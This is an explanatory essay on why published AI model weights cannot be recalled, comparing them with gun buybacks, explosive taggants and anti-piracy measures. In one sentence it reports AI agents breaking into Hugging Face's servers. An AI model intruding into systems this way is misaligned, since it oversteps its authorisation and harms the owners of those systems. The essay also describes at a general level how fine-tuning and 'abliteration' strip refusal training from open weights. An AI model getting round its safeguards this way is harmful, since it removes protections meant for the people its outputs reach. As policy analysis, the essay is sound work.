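# Why released AI model weights cannot be recalled, and which controls still work

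## What are model weights, and how do they leave their developer's control?

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers store them as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Some companies publish the file so that people can do this, while others keep it on their own servers and sell access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts, describes publication as irreversible because websites can take the file down but cannot remove the copies that people have already made.

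This property is a problem if the weights are dangerous. Governments have controlled guns and explosives partly by seizing them and buying them back, while the remaining stock wore out or was used up. A recall in this strict sense removes a product from everyone who has it, rather than only stopping further supply. Whether anything similar could work for weights depends on what a person needs to use the file and how the file leaves its developer's control.

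### Training and inference

A language model is a very long calculation. It converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with its weights through many layers, and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training finds weights that make the predictions good. The developer starts from near-random values, has the model predict text whose continuation the developer already has, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The computers repeat this over trillions of tokens for large language models, according to *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The model's abilities exist only as the values of its weights, not as rules written by an engineer. Those values are expensive to produce. Bengio and colleagues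 put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Inference, or running a finished model, does not change the weights and costs very little compared with training. In *Introducing Amazon Ergo*, Amazon (2026) reports that its new model Ergo took an average of 14.3 minutes and $1.41 to finish a software-engineering task in the company's own tests. At that rate, $100 million, which is less than a leading model costs to develop, would pay for about 70 million tasks. Amazon charges $1 per million tokens a customer sends to Ergo and $3 per million tokens it produces, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

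Running a model takes hardware each time, and large models need a lot of it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, required at least eight Nvidia H100 chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Some small models run on a personal computer. People who cannot buy the chips can rent them from a cloud company. None of these users has to pay to train the model again, because every copy of the file contains the result of the training the developer already paid for.

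### What a host can do that a publisher cannot

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users reach it through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send it requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Bengio and colleagues describe a finer scale, from models no outsider can access, through chat services and APIs, to downloadable weights and finally releases that include the training data and code. For recall, the important difference is whether users send requests to the model or have a copy of its weights.

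Few releases reach the open end of that scale. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A holder, meaning anyone with a copy of the weights, therefore usually lacks the means to reproduce them, but can still use the model.

The provider of a hosted model can log the requests it receives, screen them for signs of misuse and refuse to answer. It can make users identify themselves and then, as Solaiman and colleagues point out, limit or block any of them at any time. A fix to the model on the provider's servers reaches every user at once, and as a last resort the provider can switch the model off. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a 2026 case in which Anthropic found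 people using its hosted model Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The company banned and reported accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Each of these steps required the model to be on a system that Anthropic oversaw.

A developer that publishes weights has none of these powers over copies that other people run. According to NTIA, the developer cannot revoke access or moderate how the model is used. It can release a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it.

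Training a model to refuse harmful requests builds that safeguard into its weights, so everyone who downloads them receives it. When the French company Mistral opened the weights of Mistral Large 4 in autumn 2026, it reported that the model refused 96.6% of harmful requests on average across three public tests. But Mistral also warned that the protections on its own API do not carry over to anyone who hosts the model independently, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Those who run the model themselves have to build their own protections, which people with bad intentions will not do.

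A host's controls also affect people with legitimate purposes. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading hosted models had misclassified its reverse-engineering as an attack. Governments can cut off access too. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which iXBT's report links to greater demand for European models that export controls could not affect. CBS News describes a July letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that openness lets more people find and repair flaws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,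 replied days later that the opposite seemed to him at least as likely.

### What a holder can do with the file

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of new examples, which changes the weights and so the model's behaviour. A user might fine-tune a model on text in a language that the original training neglected. NTIA judges that such customisation typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch, and expects the gap to widen. Still, full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took 3.25 terabytes of memory, about four times as much as loading the model at its original precision. Narrower methods such as low-rank adaptation need less memory because they leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of extra numbers beside them. The same techniques can train refusals away, and whoever does this can pass the altered file to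 people who could not have done it themselves. A related procedure called abliteration removes a model's tendency to refuse, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models when it searched Hugging Face for "abliterated". That figure counts uploads, not users or acts of harm, but it suggests that people who want to misuse a model seldom have to alter it themselves.

Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. Developers commonly use 16 bits, or two bytes, for each weight. The strongest open-weight model of late 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, so it takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits. At 4 bits it takes up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, but the rounding is coarser and the output is sometimes poorer. Quantisation needs no new training data, and it reduces the hardware required for inference. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*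 reports that Ergo needs 16 chips at 16 bits, eight at 8 bits and four at 4 bits. These are still data-centre chips, so keeping a copy of such a model is far easier than running it. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* stresses the gap between downloading a model and running it at home, and considers Kimi K3.1 Pro practically out of reach for a single machine with consumer graphics cards.

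### Release, leak and theft

Weights become diffused, in the sense that people outside the developer's control hold them, by one of three routes.

Most weights outside their developer's control are there because the developer chose to publish them. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own API on 23 October 2026. It put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November, a release that TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) also reported. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, gives one command to install the necessary software and another to start the model. Mistral published an earlier model over BitTorrent, where users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so there is no central site to remove it from.

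A developer who publishes weights on purpose can first set licence terms and take steps to limit malicious use. Moonshot's licence allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a company that sells it as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Such licences bind people who have something to lose in court, and NTIA notes that restrictions on use can be hard to enforce. Moonshot also says it left cybersecurity data out of training to limit such use. By its own measurement, the published model solves 81% of the problems in an internal security test, a modest drop from the 90.5% solved by an unrestricted version.

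In a leak, someone with authorised access to the weights passes them to people without it. Each outsider the developer gives the file to is another person who could leak it. Meta announced its LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 for approved researchers and officials only, but the weights were available on the internet by 3 March (Björkegren, 2026, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*).

An intruder who never had a right to the weights could also steal them, though the evidence for this is thinner. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, so the case for worrying rests on motive and opportunity. A successful thief would get a model without spending the hundreds of millions of dollars it cost to develop. Research cited by Bengio and colleagues indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers,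 and some remedies, such as securing the hardware supply, would probably take years. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and the owner may not notice the theft or may not disclose it. Theft would also tend to release more capable models, since hosted models are on average ahead of open-weight ones, and it would do so without the testing and preparation that a developer can carry out before a planned release.

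People often confuse the loss of weights with unauthorised use of a hosted model, for instance with a stolen API key, the password-like code that identifies a paying customer. The intruder gets answers at someone else's expense, possibly to harmful questions, but the weights stay with the provider. Once the provider notices, it can end this access by cancelling the key.

The other is distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another by using the other's outputs as training data. Companies do this openly with their own models. The Chinese company DeepSeek produced small distilled versions of its R1 model, and a personal computer can run the smaller ones. An outsider can also attempt it on a hosted model by sending a great many requests and collecting the answers. This produces a new set of weights that approximates some of the original's behaviour, while the original file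 stays on the provider's servers. The provider can slow or block the collection of further answers, but it cannot switch off the imitation, which becomes another open-weight model if the imitator publishes it. Distillation can therefore spread a capability even when the original weights are perfectly secure.

### Who publishes weights in late 2026

Chinese companies lead in publishing model weights. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all been major publishers. In the United States, Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model at this level, on 1 December 2026. Meta, Google and OpenAI also publish some weights, though Google and OpenAI mainly sell access to hosted models. Mistral is the leading European publisher. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its Claude models.

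The best open-weight models are close behind the best hosted ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared them on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale built for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The open-weight models Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo scored 337 and 323, which put them roughly three and six months behind the best hosted models.

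Kimi K3.1 Pro's standing against its competitors varies more by task than a single index can show. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Moonshot reports 65.7 for Kimi, 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers' results for their own products deserve suspicion, but Amazon, a competitor with no motive to flatter Moonshot, ran the same test and got 63.3 for Kimi. Kimi trails much further in scientific work, where Amazon's comparison gives it 35.7 on Terminal-Bench Science and Claude Fable 5.2 70.2. On ExploitBench, which tests the exploitation of software flaws, Moonshot reports 74.7 for Kimi and 100 for Astra. In Agent Arena, a ranking that draws on more than 17,500 sessions in which real users gave Kimi long tasks, it came first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall.

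So the files already in circulation have abilities that, at least in programming, only the best hosted models had a few months earlier, and neither Moonshot nor Amazon can get those files back. Police, customs officers and regulators have many tools for controlling dangerous technologies, most of which they developed for physical objects. Which of those tools still work on files that anyone can copy?

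## Why can guns and explosives be collected when model weights cannot?

The number of weapons in a country rises as makers and importers add new ones. It falls as old ones wear out, as people use them up and as the authorities take them away. For any year this gives an equation:

next year's stock = (1 − decay rate) × this year's stock + new supply − removals

The decay rate is the share of the stock that becomes unusable within the year. Seizures and buybacks increase removals, while licensing and import bans reduce new supply. Serial numbers and chemical tags help investigators identify who last held an item, but they do not directly change the total.

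### Seizure and buybacks

To seize a gun, police need the legal power to take it and need to know where it is, which a register helps them find out. In Australia, police seize a licensed owner's gun if someone obtains a domestic violence order against that owner. Guns that aren't on a register are much harder to find. New South Wales's Firearms Trafficking Unit, set up in September 1999, seized only 216 guns in its first eighteen months, even with undercover purchases, according to Reuter and Mouzos (2003), in *Australia*. A few years earlier, owners in the same state had handed in about 155,000 guns when the government paid for them.

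That payment was part of the largest gun buyback of its time. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania in April 1996, Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles and self-loading and pump-action shotguns, and to buy them from their owners at market value. Owners handed in 643,726 banned guns in 1996 and 1997, for which the government paid about A$320 million, or A$500 per gun. Nobody knew exactly how many guns the country had, but a survey after the buyback suggested 2.5 million. Reuter and Mouzos inferred from this that there had been about 3.2 million before, so the buyback removed roughly 20% of all guns. Estimates of the share of banned guns it collected range from 40% to 80%.

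A buyback works only if owners prefer the money to the gun and cannot easily replace what they sell. Australia met both conditions unusually well. Keeping a banned gun became a crime, punishable by up to fourteen years in prison in New South Wales. The country has no land borders, and its one gun manufacturer sold almost nothing to private buyers. The money also seems to have mattered. When New South Wales held a four-month amnesty without payment in 2001, owners registered 72,000 guns but gave up only 5,772.

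Researchers still disagree about how many deaths the Australian buyback prevented. In *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, Leigh and Neill (2010) tested whether gun deaths fell most in the states where owners handed in the most guns. Owners handed in 7,302 guns per 100,000 residents in Tasmania, but 1,698 in the Australian Capital Territory. Leigh and Neill estimated that removing 3,500 guns per 100,000 people cut firearm suicides by close to 80%, with no significant change in deaths by other means. Their estimate for firearm homicides was similarly large but much less precise. They also acknowledged that new licensing and storage rules arrived at the same time, and may have changed most in the states that had been laxest.

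Other researchers do not dispute that some 650,000 guns left private hands, but they doubt that this explains the fall. According to Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2021), in *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?*, a 2016 study by Chapman and colleagues found that the pattern Leigh and Neill had reported also appeared in deaths that did not involve guns. This suggests that something else may have changed in the same states. *The Australian firearms buyback and its effect on gun deaths* reports that a search for sudden breaks in the national figures found no large effect on firearm homicides or suicides. Reuter and Mouzos had expected little effect because the banned types had seldom been used in crime or suicide. In *The Effects of the 1996 National Firearms Agreement in Australia*, a review of this literature, Ramchand and Saunders concluded that the strongest evidence is consistent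 with fewer firearm suicides, mass shootings and killings of women, although homicides, suicides and mass shootings had been declining before 1996.

American buybacks have been voluntary, local and small. Ferrazares and colleagues identified 339 of them in 277 cities between 1991 and 2015, and half of those with known totals collected 157 guns or fewer. Using police records, they compared changes in gun crime in cities that held buybacks with changes in other cities. They found no reduction, and could rule out a fall of more than about 1% in the following year. Charbonneau (2023), in *Gun Buyback Programs in the United States*, cautions that studies could miss a real benefit when owners turn in such a tiny fraction of a community's guns. At the average of 397 guns each, all 339 buybacks together would have collected about 135,000 guns from a national stock of more than 393 million. American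 manufacturers made 9.4 million guns in 2015, a rate at which they could have replaced that many in a little over five days.

A buyback can also encourage the gun trade it is meant to shrink, unless new guns are scarce or expensive. Baltimore held the first American buyback in 1974 and paid $50 per gun. The police commissioner asked for federal money to continue, but the agency responsible refused, partly because anyone who could buy a gun for less than $50 could sell it to the police at a profit.

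Australia is now holding another gun buyback. In December 2025 a shooting at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney killed 15 people, and the accused had obtained their guns legally, according to The Straits Times' *Australia’s capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack*. The buyback opened in New South Wales on 2 November 2026. Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026) reports that owners surrendered 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to hand in another 8,946. Together these are just under 1% of the guns in the state. It is too early to judge the scheme, which will pay more for expensive guns from early 2027. But only two of the country's eight states and territories have joined the national scheme, whereas all eight took part in 1996.

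### Serial numbers and chemical tags

Police can trace a gun by its serial number. The manufacturer stamps a different number on each gun, sellers record who bought it, and police who recover it follow the records to the last registered owner. Tracing requires a mark that stays on the object and an unbroken chain of records. Queensland's law after Port Arthur at first allowed owners to take "inoperable" guns off the register. Two dealers sold a substantial number of such guns, and people reassembled them in other states, where the police had no registration information. Queensland then changed the law.

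Registration also seems to help with collection, though less than one might expect. Owners in Victoria, the only Australian state that had already required all firearms to be registered, gave up about 70% of the newly banned guns, compared with perhaps 50% in New South Wales and Queensland. But police in Tasmania, which had no such register, estimated 90%. The massacre had happened in Tasmania, and public feeling may have increased collection there more than a register could have.

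An explosion destroys any number printed on the wrapper, so tracing explosives requires a different kind of mark. In the 1970s the US company 3M developed identification taggants, microscopic plastic chips with coloured layers that formed a code. Manufacturers would mix these chips into each batch. After a bombing, investigators would search the debris for surviving chips, read the code under magnification and use it to look up the batch's last legal buyers, who might include the bomber or someone the bomber had stolen from. Engineers were also working on detection taggants, tiny capsules that give off a distinctive vapour, so that airport machines could sense explosives inside a suitcase.

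The US Senate considered making both kinds of taggant compulsory and asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment to evaluate them. The office's report, *Taggants in Explosives* (1980), mainly reviewed other people's tests and drew on interviews with manufacturers, users and police. Its staff also supervised a few trials in which investigators tried to recover chips from blown-up cars, and sent a questionnaire to about 950 members of a police chiefs' association, of whom some 15% replied. The questionnaire mistakenly implied that a chip would identify one buyer instead of a list of buyers, which may have made taggants sound more useful than they were.

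The pilot's results were inconclusive. At high concentrations and temperatures, the 3M chips reacted with one type of smokeless gunpowder and with one booster, an explosive that sets off a larger charge. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that manufacturers could not safely add the chips to those products until the problem was solved. Four companies had tagged 6.4 million pounds of explosives (about 2,900 tonnes), but taggants had played a part in only one criminal case that had reached court. The investigators and prosecutors in that case found them very helpful. Switzerland made identification taggants compulsory in 1980. According to *History of Taggant Research and Use*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, the Swiss reported some success in solving bombings, but experts dispute how well this would carry over to the American industry, which is larger and different.

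Tagging also fails if a bomber can make explosives from untagged ingredients. The National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998) singles out ammonium nitrate and urea, both common fertilisers, as especially difficult because so many people use them for legitimate purposes.

### Licensing the ingredients

The European Union tries to control such ingredients at the point of sale. Regulation (EU) 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, covers explosives precursors, the chemicals used in homemade explosives. Members of the public may not buy, import, possess or use certain precursors above set concentrations. The limit for hydrogen peroxide, which in weak solution is a common bleach and disinfectant, is 12% by weight. A member state may license some of these chemicals at higher concentrations, up to a second limit, for individuals with a legitimate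 need.

Businesses and farmers can still buy restricted precursors for their work, but the seller has to check the customer's identity and trade and keep a record for eighteen months. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions to the authorities within 24 hours, including those for common chemicals such as acetone, which anyone may buy without a licence. The effect on bombings is hard to measure, because attacks are rare and nobody can tell how many plots ended because a seller refused a sale.

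Licensing takes nothing away from people who already have the material. It controls new supply, and it depends on explosives being usable only once. Someone who has built one bomb needs more ingredients for the next, and each purchase gives a seller another chance to notice something odd.

### How fast do stocks of weapons shrink by themselves?

Guns hardly shrink in number at all without intervention. Reuter and Mouzos considered an average life of fifty years, which means that about 2% of the stock wears out annually. Australia imported about 57,000 guns a year between 1988 and 1997, so at that rate imports would barely have maintained its 3.2 million guns. Putting these figures and the buyback into the stock equation gives

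0.98 × 3,200,000 + 57,000 − 644,000 ≈ 2,550,000

Wear removed 64,000 guns, a tenth as many as the buyback. Even if a government stopped every import, guns would take generations to wear out.

The effect of a one-time removal does not last either if new supply continues. After the buyback, imports fell to about 30,000 a year. Leigh and Neill calculated that at this rate the stock would take around 20 years to recover, even if no gun ever wore out. By 2025 Australia had a record 4,113,735 guns, more than before Port Arthur, according to The Straits Times' *Australian government says firearms hit a record high in 2025*. If the survey estimate of 2.5 million in 1997 was about right, the stock had since grown by an average of 58,000 guns a year. The population grew by about half over the same period, so there were still fewer guns per person than in 1996.

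Unlike guns, ammunition and explosives get used up. A cartridge kept cool and dry can remain usable for decades, but it can be fired only once. Many commercial explosives also have a shelf life of months or a few years, after which they become unreliable or dangerous to handle. Mines and quarries therefore keep buying more, and a rule that applies only to new products, such as a requirement for taggants, would cover most of the commercial stock fairly soon. Old stocks of guns mostly do not run down by themselves, and governments have controlled them through supply, licensing and removal.

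### What changes for a file

Each gun takes steel, machine time and labour to make. Copying a file costs almost nothing by comparison. The largest version of LLaMA, the Meta model that leaked in 2023, has 65 billion weights, which fill 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. A connection that carries one gigabit per second can transfer them in about 17 minutes. Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 1.4 terabytes in its 4-bit form, would take about three hours over the same connection.

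Copying also changes the equation. The supply of new guns comes from factories and importers, which a government can license or close, and it does not depend on how many guns people already have. With a file, each holder can supply others:

next period's copies = (1 − loss rate + copying rate) × current copies − removals

If every holder of the 130-gigabyte file sent it to one new person every 17 minutes, one copy would become more than 1,000 within three hours. Real files spread more slowly, since most people never pass them on and home connections usually upload at lower speeds. But to reduce the number of copies, the authorities have to remove them faster than holders make new ones, and they cannot slow the copying by closing a factory.

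Weights are also what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's copy takes nothing away from anyone else's. Seizing a gun takes it away from its owner, but when police seize a hard drive, the person who supplied the file still has it, and the suspect may have a backup. A buyback would be counterproductive, because holders could sell the government one copy, keep another, and make more to sell. The objection to Baltimore's $50 offer was that some guns cost less than that. Copying a file costs so little that nearly any price would reward people for making more copies. Design files for 3D-printed guns are non-rival too, although police can still seize the printed guns.

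A file also does not wear out. Individual copies disappear when disks fail or people delete large files to free up space, but a copy made before then is identical to the original, and running the model does not change the weights. Someone who copies the file to a new drive every few years can keep it indefinitely. The model may lose some of its value as better ones appear, but it will still work exactly as it did when it was released.

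Counting the copies of a released model is close to impossible. Even guns are hard to count, and some estimates for Australia before the buyback ran as high as 11 million, over three times the figure that Reuter and Mouzos thought likely. But guns pass through customs, dealers keep records, and researchers can survey households about what they own. A website can count downloads of a model, but one person may download it five times and another may share a single download with a whole laboratory. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run smaller models on their own machines, away from the monitoring possible in a cloud service. An authority that had deleted 50,000 copies would not know whether it had reached most holders or very few. A serial number or other mark in the file could identify the model but not the holder,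 because everyone who downloads a public file gets the same one.

Finally, once weights are released, "there is no 'undo' function if significant harms materialize", as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) write in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. A developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who wants to exploit the flaw has every reason to keep using the old one. Even when holders cooperate, officials cannot confirm that every copy has been deleted. When a gun owner hands over a weapon and officials destroy it, both sides can see that it is gone. Someone who deletes a file has nothing to hand over and may have kept another copy.

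Because released weights cannot be recalled, a hospital or government that has downloaded a model does not have to fear that a foreign company will switch it off. This benefit matters most in countries that cannot train large models themselves. Gomes cites a finding that public cloud companies had data-centre regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics chips that AI models usually run on. He argues that open weights are one of the main ways for countries without such resources to gain their own AI capacity, and accepts that this benefit cannot be separated from the security risks. Seger and colleagues agree that open release has brought large net benefits for most software and AI so far. They object to it only for some highly capable future models, and recommend that developers first look for less risky ways to get the same benefits. The two sides disagree largely about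 how dangerous a model must be before permanence becomes a reason to withhold it, and neither suggests that a developer could recall it after release.

### How many copies have to survive?

Suppose that 1,000 people each hold a copy, and that a campaign is so effective that each of them loses it with probability 0.99. If their chances are independent, the probability that all of them lose it is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004

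or about 1 in 23,000. On average ten copies survive. To have even a 50% chance of eliminating the file, the campaign would have to succeed with each holder 99.93% of the time. No gun programme has come near such a figure, and Australia's had the advantages of a ban, an isolated country and a generous budget.

The result depends heavily on the number of holders. The same 99% success rate gives a 90% chance that no copy survives with ten holders, but only 37% with 100. A developer that discovers a leak while only a few known partners have the file may have a realistic chance of getting every copy deleted, provided that the partners cooperate and have not passed it on. That chance disappears soon after the file reaches a public website.

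The example assumes that each holder deletes their copy independently, which is a simplification. One legal notice could remove the copies of everyone who relied on the same storage company, and a national ban might lead most businesses in a country to delete theirs on the same day. Such links make it more likely that many copies disappear together, so the chance of complete success is higher than in the example. But it is much higher only if the same measure reaches practically everyone. Neither the notice nor the ban would reach a person abroad who keeps a copy on an unplugged drive, and one remaining copy is enough for the recall to fail.

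Partial removal achieves far more with guns than with files. If a campaign removed 99% of 1,000 guns, the ten left could arm only ten people at a time. Australia removed only about 20% of its guns, and there is still a reasonable case that this saved lives, because someone who no longer owns a gun cannot use it in a moment of despair or rage. If the authorities deleted 99.9% of a million copies of a file, the 1,000 left would need only ten rounds of doubling to pass a million again. Until then, anyone who could find a person with a copy could still obtain a complete and undamaged one.

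### What removal still achieves

Removal makes the file harder to find, which has some value. Enforcement has a comparable effect on illegal guns, making them harder to buy. Police in New South Wales collected black-market prices for five kinds of gun, and four of them cost at least four times the shop price. A buyer also needs the right contacts and risks dealing with an undercover officer.

When a large website takes down a model, people lose the search result that led to it, the installation instructions and some assurance that the file is genuine. They may have to use a slower source, and its copy could contain malicious software. Established companies will usually stop offering the model too, because they have customers and assets to lose. This probably deters people with a passing interest, but it does much less to stop a group that is prepared to spend months on an attack and can easily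 spare an afternoon to search. Black-market sellers would also struggle to keep prices high, since every buyer could sell an identical copy for less.

Gomes argues that restricting access can backfire by moving people from services that someone can audit to places where nobody is watching. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips despite export controls, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns weights that a website has taken down. The argument is also weaker for people who already run a model on their own computers, because their use was never visible to the website that supplied the file. A takedown does, however, remove the public page where the developer could post warnings and a corrected version for the people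 who would have used them.

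## What did the fight against software piracy achieve?

Software companies, record labels and film studios were trying to control copyable files decades before anyone worried about AI weights. They wanted more people to pay, which did not require recovering every illegal copy. They made copying harder, sued those who helped with it and eventually sold something more convenient. Most of the careful measurements of how well these methods worked come from films, music and games, but makers of other software used them too.

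### Copy protection and the law against breaking it

Some copy-protected programs check for something that identifies one computer, such as the number of its network card, and will not start on any other. Other systems encrypt a file and give the key only to approved players. Both are weak because paying customers must be able to use what they bought, so their machines contain everything needed to unlock it. A skilled user can extract the key or alter the code that performs the check. Biddle, England and colleagues observed in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002) that people had broken every software copy-protection system deployed up to then.

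The film industry encrypted its DVDs. In 1999 a Norwegian teenager, Jon Lech Johansen, and two anonymous collaborators released DeCSS, a short program that removed the encryption. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which prohibits breaking such protection and distributing tools for doing so. A court ordered the magazine to take DeCSS off its website and stop linking to other copies. But the code had already spread to many other sites and newsgroups, and people printed it on T-shirts. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003.

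The next generation of discs, HD DVD and Blu-ray, used a system called AACS. Early in 2007 a hobbyist published a key that unlocked the films released so far. The key was 16 bytes long, or 32 written characters. The consortium behind AACS sent legal notices to websites that displayed it, and on 1 May the news site Digg began deleting users' posts that contained it. Users then posted the key so often that it filled the front page, and Digg stopped deleting the posts the same day. The consortium changed the key for new discs, but someone posted the replacement before the end of the month. Even if the new key had stayed secret, the old one would have opened every disc already sold.

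Weights are much harder to pass around than a 16-byte key. The 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro is nearly 90 billion times as large, and someone has to store and transmit it, which gives the authorities more to act against. This advantage may not last. In 2002, Biddle and colleagues thought that only very determined people would download a film when they could rent one for a few dollars. Ten years later, a single file-storage site held 25 million gigabytes, much of it films.

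Copy protection can still be worthwhile if it lasts long enough. William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, studied 86 PC games released with Denuvo copy protection between 2014 and 2022, estimating their sales from user reviews and player counts. According to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*, he found that games lost about 20% of their revenue if cracked in the first week, but only 5% if cracked after six weeks. Slashdot gives the average loss as 19%, while heise online's *Games* gives 15% over the first twelve weeks. Crackers also choose which games to attack, so games cracked early may have differed from the others in ways that affected sales.

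According to heise online, a crack made practically no difference after twelve weeks because the games were earning so little by then. Copy protection that lasts three months therefore meets nearly all of a games publisher's needs. It would be much less useful for a file that is still just as dangerous a year later.

### The darknet argument

Biddle and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, had a general explanation for why locks on popular files fail. By "darknet" they meant every network and technique that people use to share such files, including handing a disc to a friend, whereas the word now usually refers to hidden websites. They started from three assumptions:

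1. Some of the people who receive a widely distributed file will have it in a form that they can copy.
2. People will copy a file if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link these people to one another.

If all three hold, a single unlocked copy can reach everyone who wants one, even if most customers could never have broken the lock themselves. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2002) called this "break once, infringe anywhere". The methods for breaking locks spread in the same way. Once DeCSS existed, people could use it without the skill needed to write it.

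The first assumption has held up well, but it does not specify how long the first unlocked copy will take to appear. Denuvo's customers were paying for that delay. With published weights there is no delay, because the developer supplies the file in a form that anyone can copy.

The second assumption was too simple. Biddle and colleagues noted that on Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, a tiny fraction of users supplied most of the files while most users only downloaded. Later research found that some people stop copying and pay when copying becomes a nuisance. The third assumption came true as home broadband spread, but the same connections let legal services deliver films and music instantly. Biddle and colleagues had advised sellers to compete with the darknet on convenience and price, because customers value a restricted song less than an unrestricted pirated copy.

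They also analysed which part of file sharing was most vulnerable to legal action. File sharing needs a way to put files in, a network to carry them, devices to play them, storage, and a search index. They thought legal action could disable only a global index, because lawyers can see anything that every user can search. If it were shut down, they expected people to share within overlapping circles of friends, where nobody could watch them. Public indexes proved harder to shut down than they expected. The Pirate Bay, a searchable index of pirated files, was still the most popular piracy site in the United Kingdom in 2012, with a reported 3.7 million UK users.

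The argument applies only to files distributed to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people. Biddle and colleagues explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets, which few people hold. The argument therefore covers published weights, but it covers a hosted model's weights only if they leak or are stolen.

### Takedown notices

The DMCA also created a quick way to get a pirated file off a website. A site that stores files for its users does not have to pay damages for their copyright infringements if it removes infringing material promptly after learning of it and closes the accounts of repeat offenders. A copyright owner starts the procedure by sending the site a notice that identifies the work and the location of the copy. The owner must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised, and whoever signs the notice must declare, under penalty of perjury, that they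 have authority to act for the owner.

The site then removes the file and notifies the uploader. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the site must put the file back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has gone to court by then. Most disputes never reach a judge, so the process is cheap enough to use on a very large scale. The procedure covers links in search engines as well as stored files.

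Takedowns seem to move some people to legal copies. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) cites research by Imke Reimers on a company that searched for pirated e-books, had websites remove them and had search engines drop the links. Sales of the protected titles rose by 15%.

But a notice covers only the copies it identifies. The site has no general duty to search for others, and someone can upload the same file elsewhere. The procedure also covers only copyright infringement, not dangerous files in general, so a developer whose licence lets everyone copy its weights has no grounds for a notice when they do.

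### Lawsuits against services and users

Napster, which made music sharing popular in 1999, left the songs on its users' computers but kept the searchable list of them on its own servers. Record companies could sue Napster over that list. Courts first ordered Napster to block searches for particular artists, such as Metallica, and then to keep all copyrighted music off its network. The number of users fell as the selection shrank.

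Gnutella had no central list and no company in charge, and anyone could write a program that connected to it. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a file-sharing company. It held that a business that promotes its software for copyright infringement is liable for its users' infringement. The ruling made it riskier to run a company based on piracy, but it could not remove the programs people already had.

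The record industry also sued thousands of individual Americans from 2003 to 2008. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues summarise a study of the early lawsuits by Sudip Bhattacharjee and co-authors, who found that people shared fewer files but that most of the music remained available.

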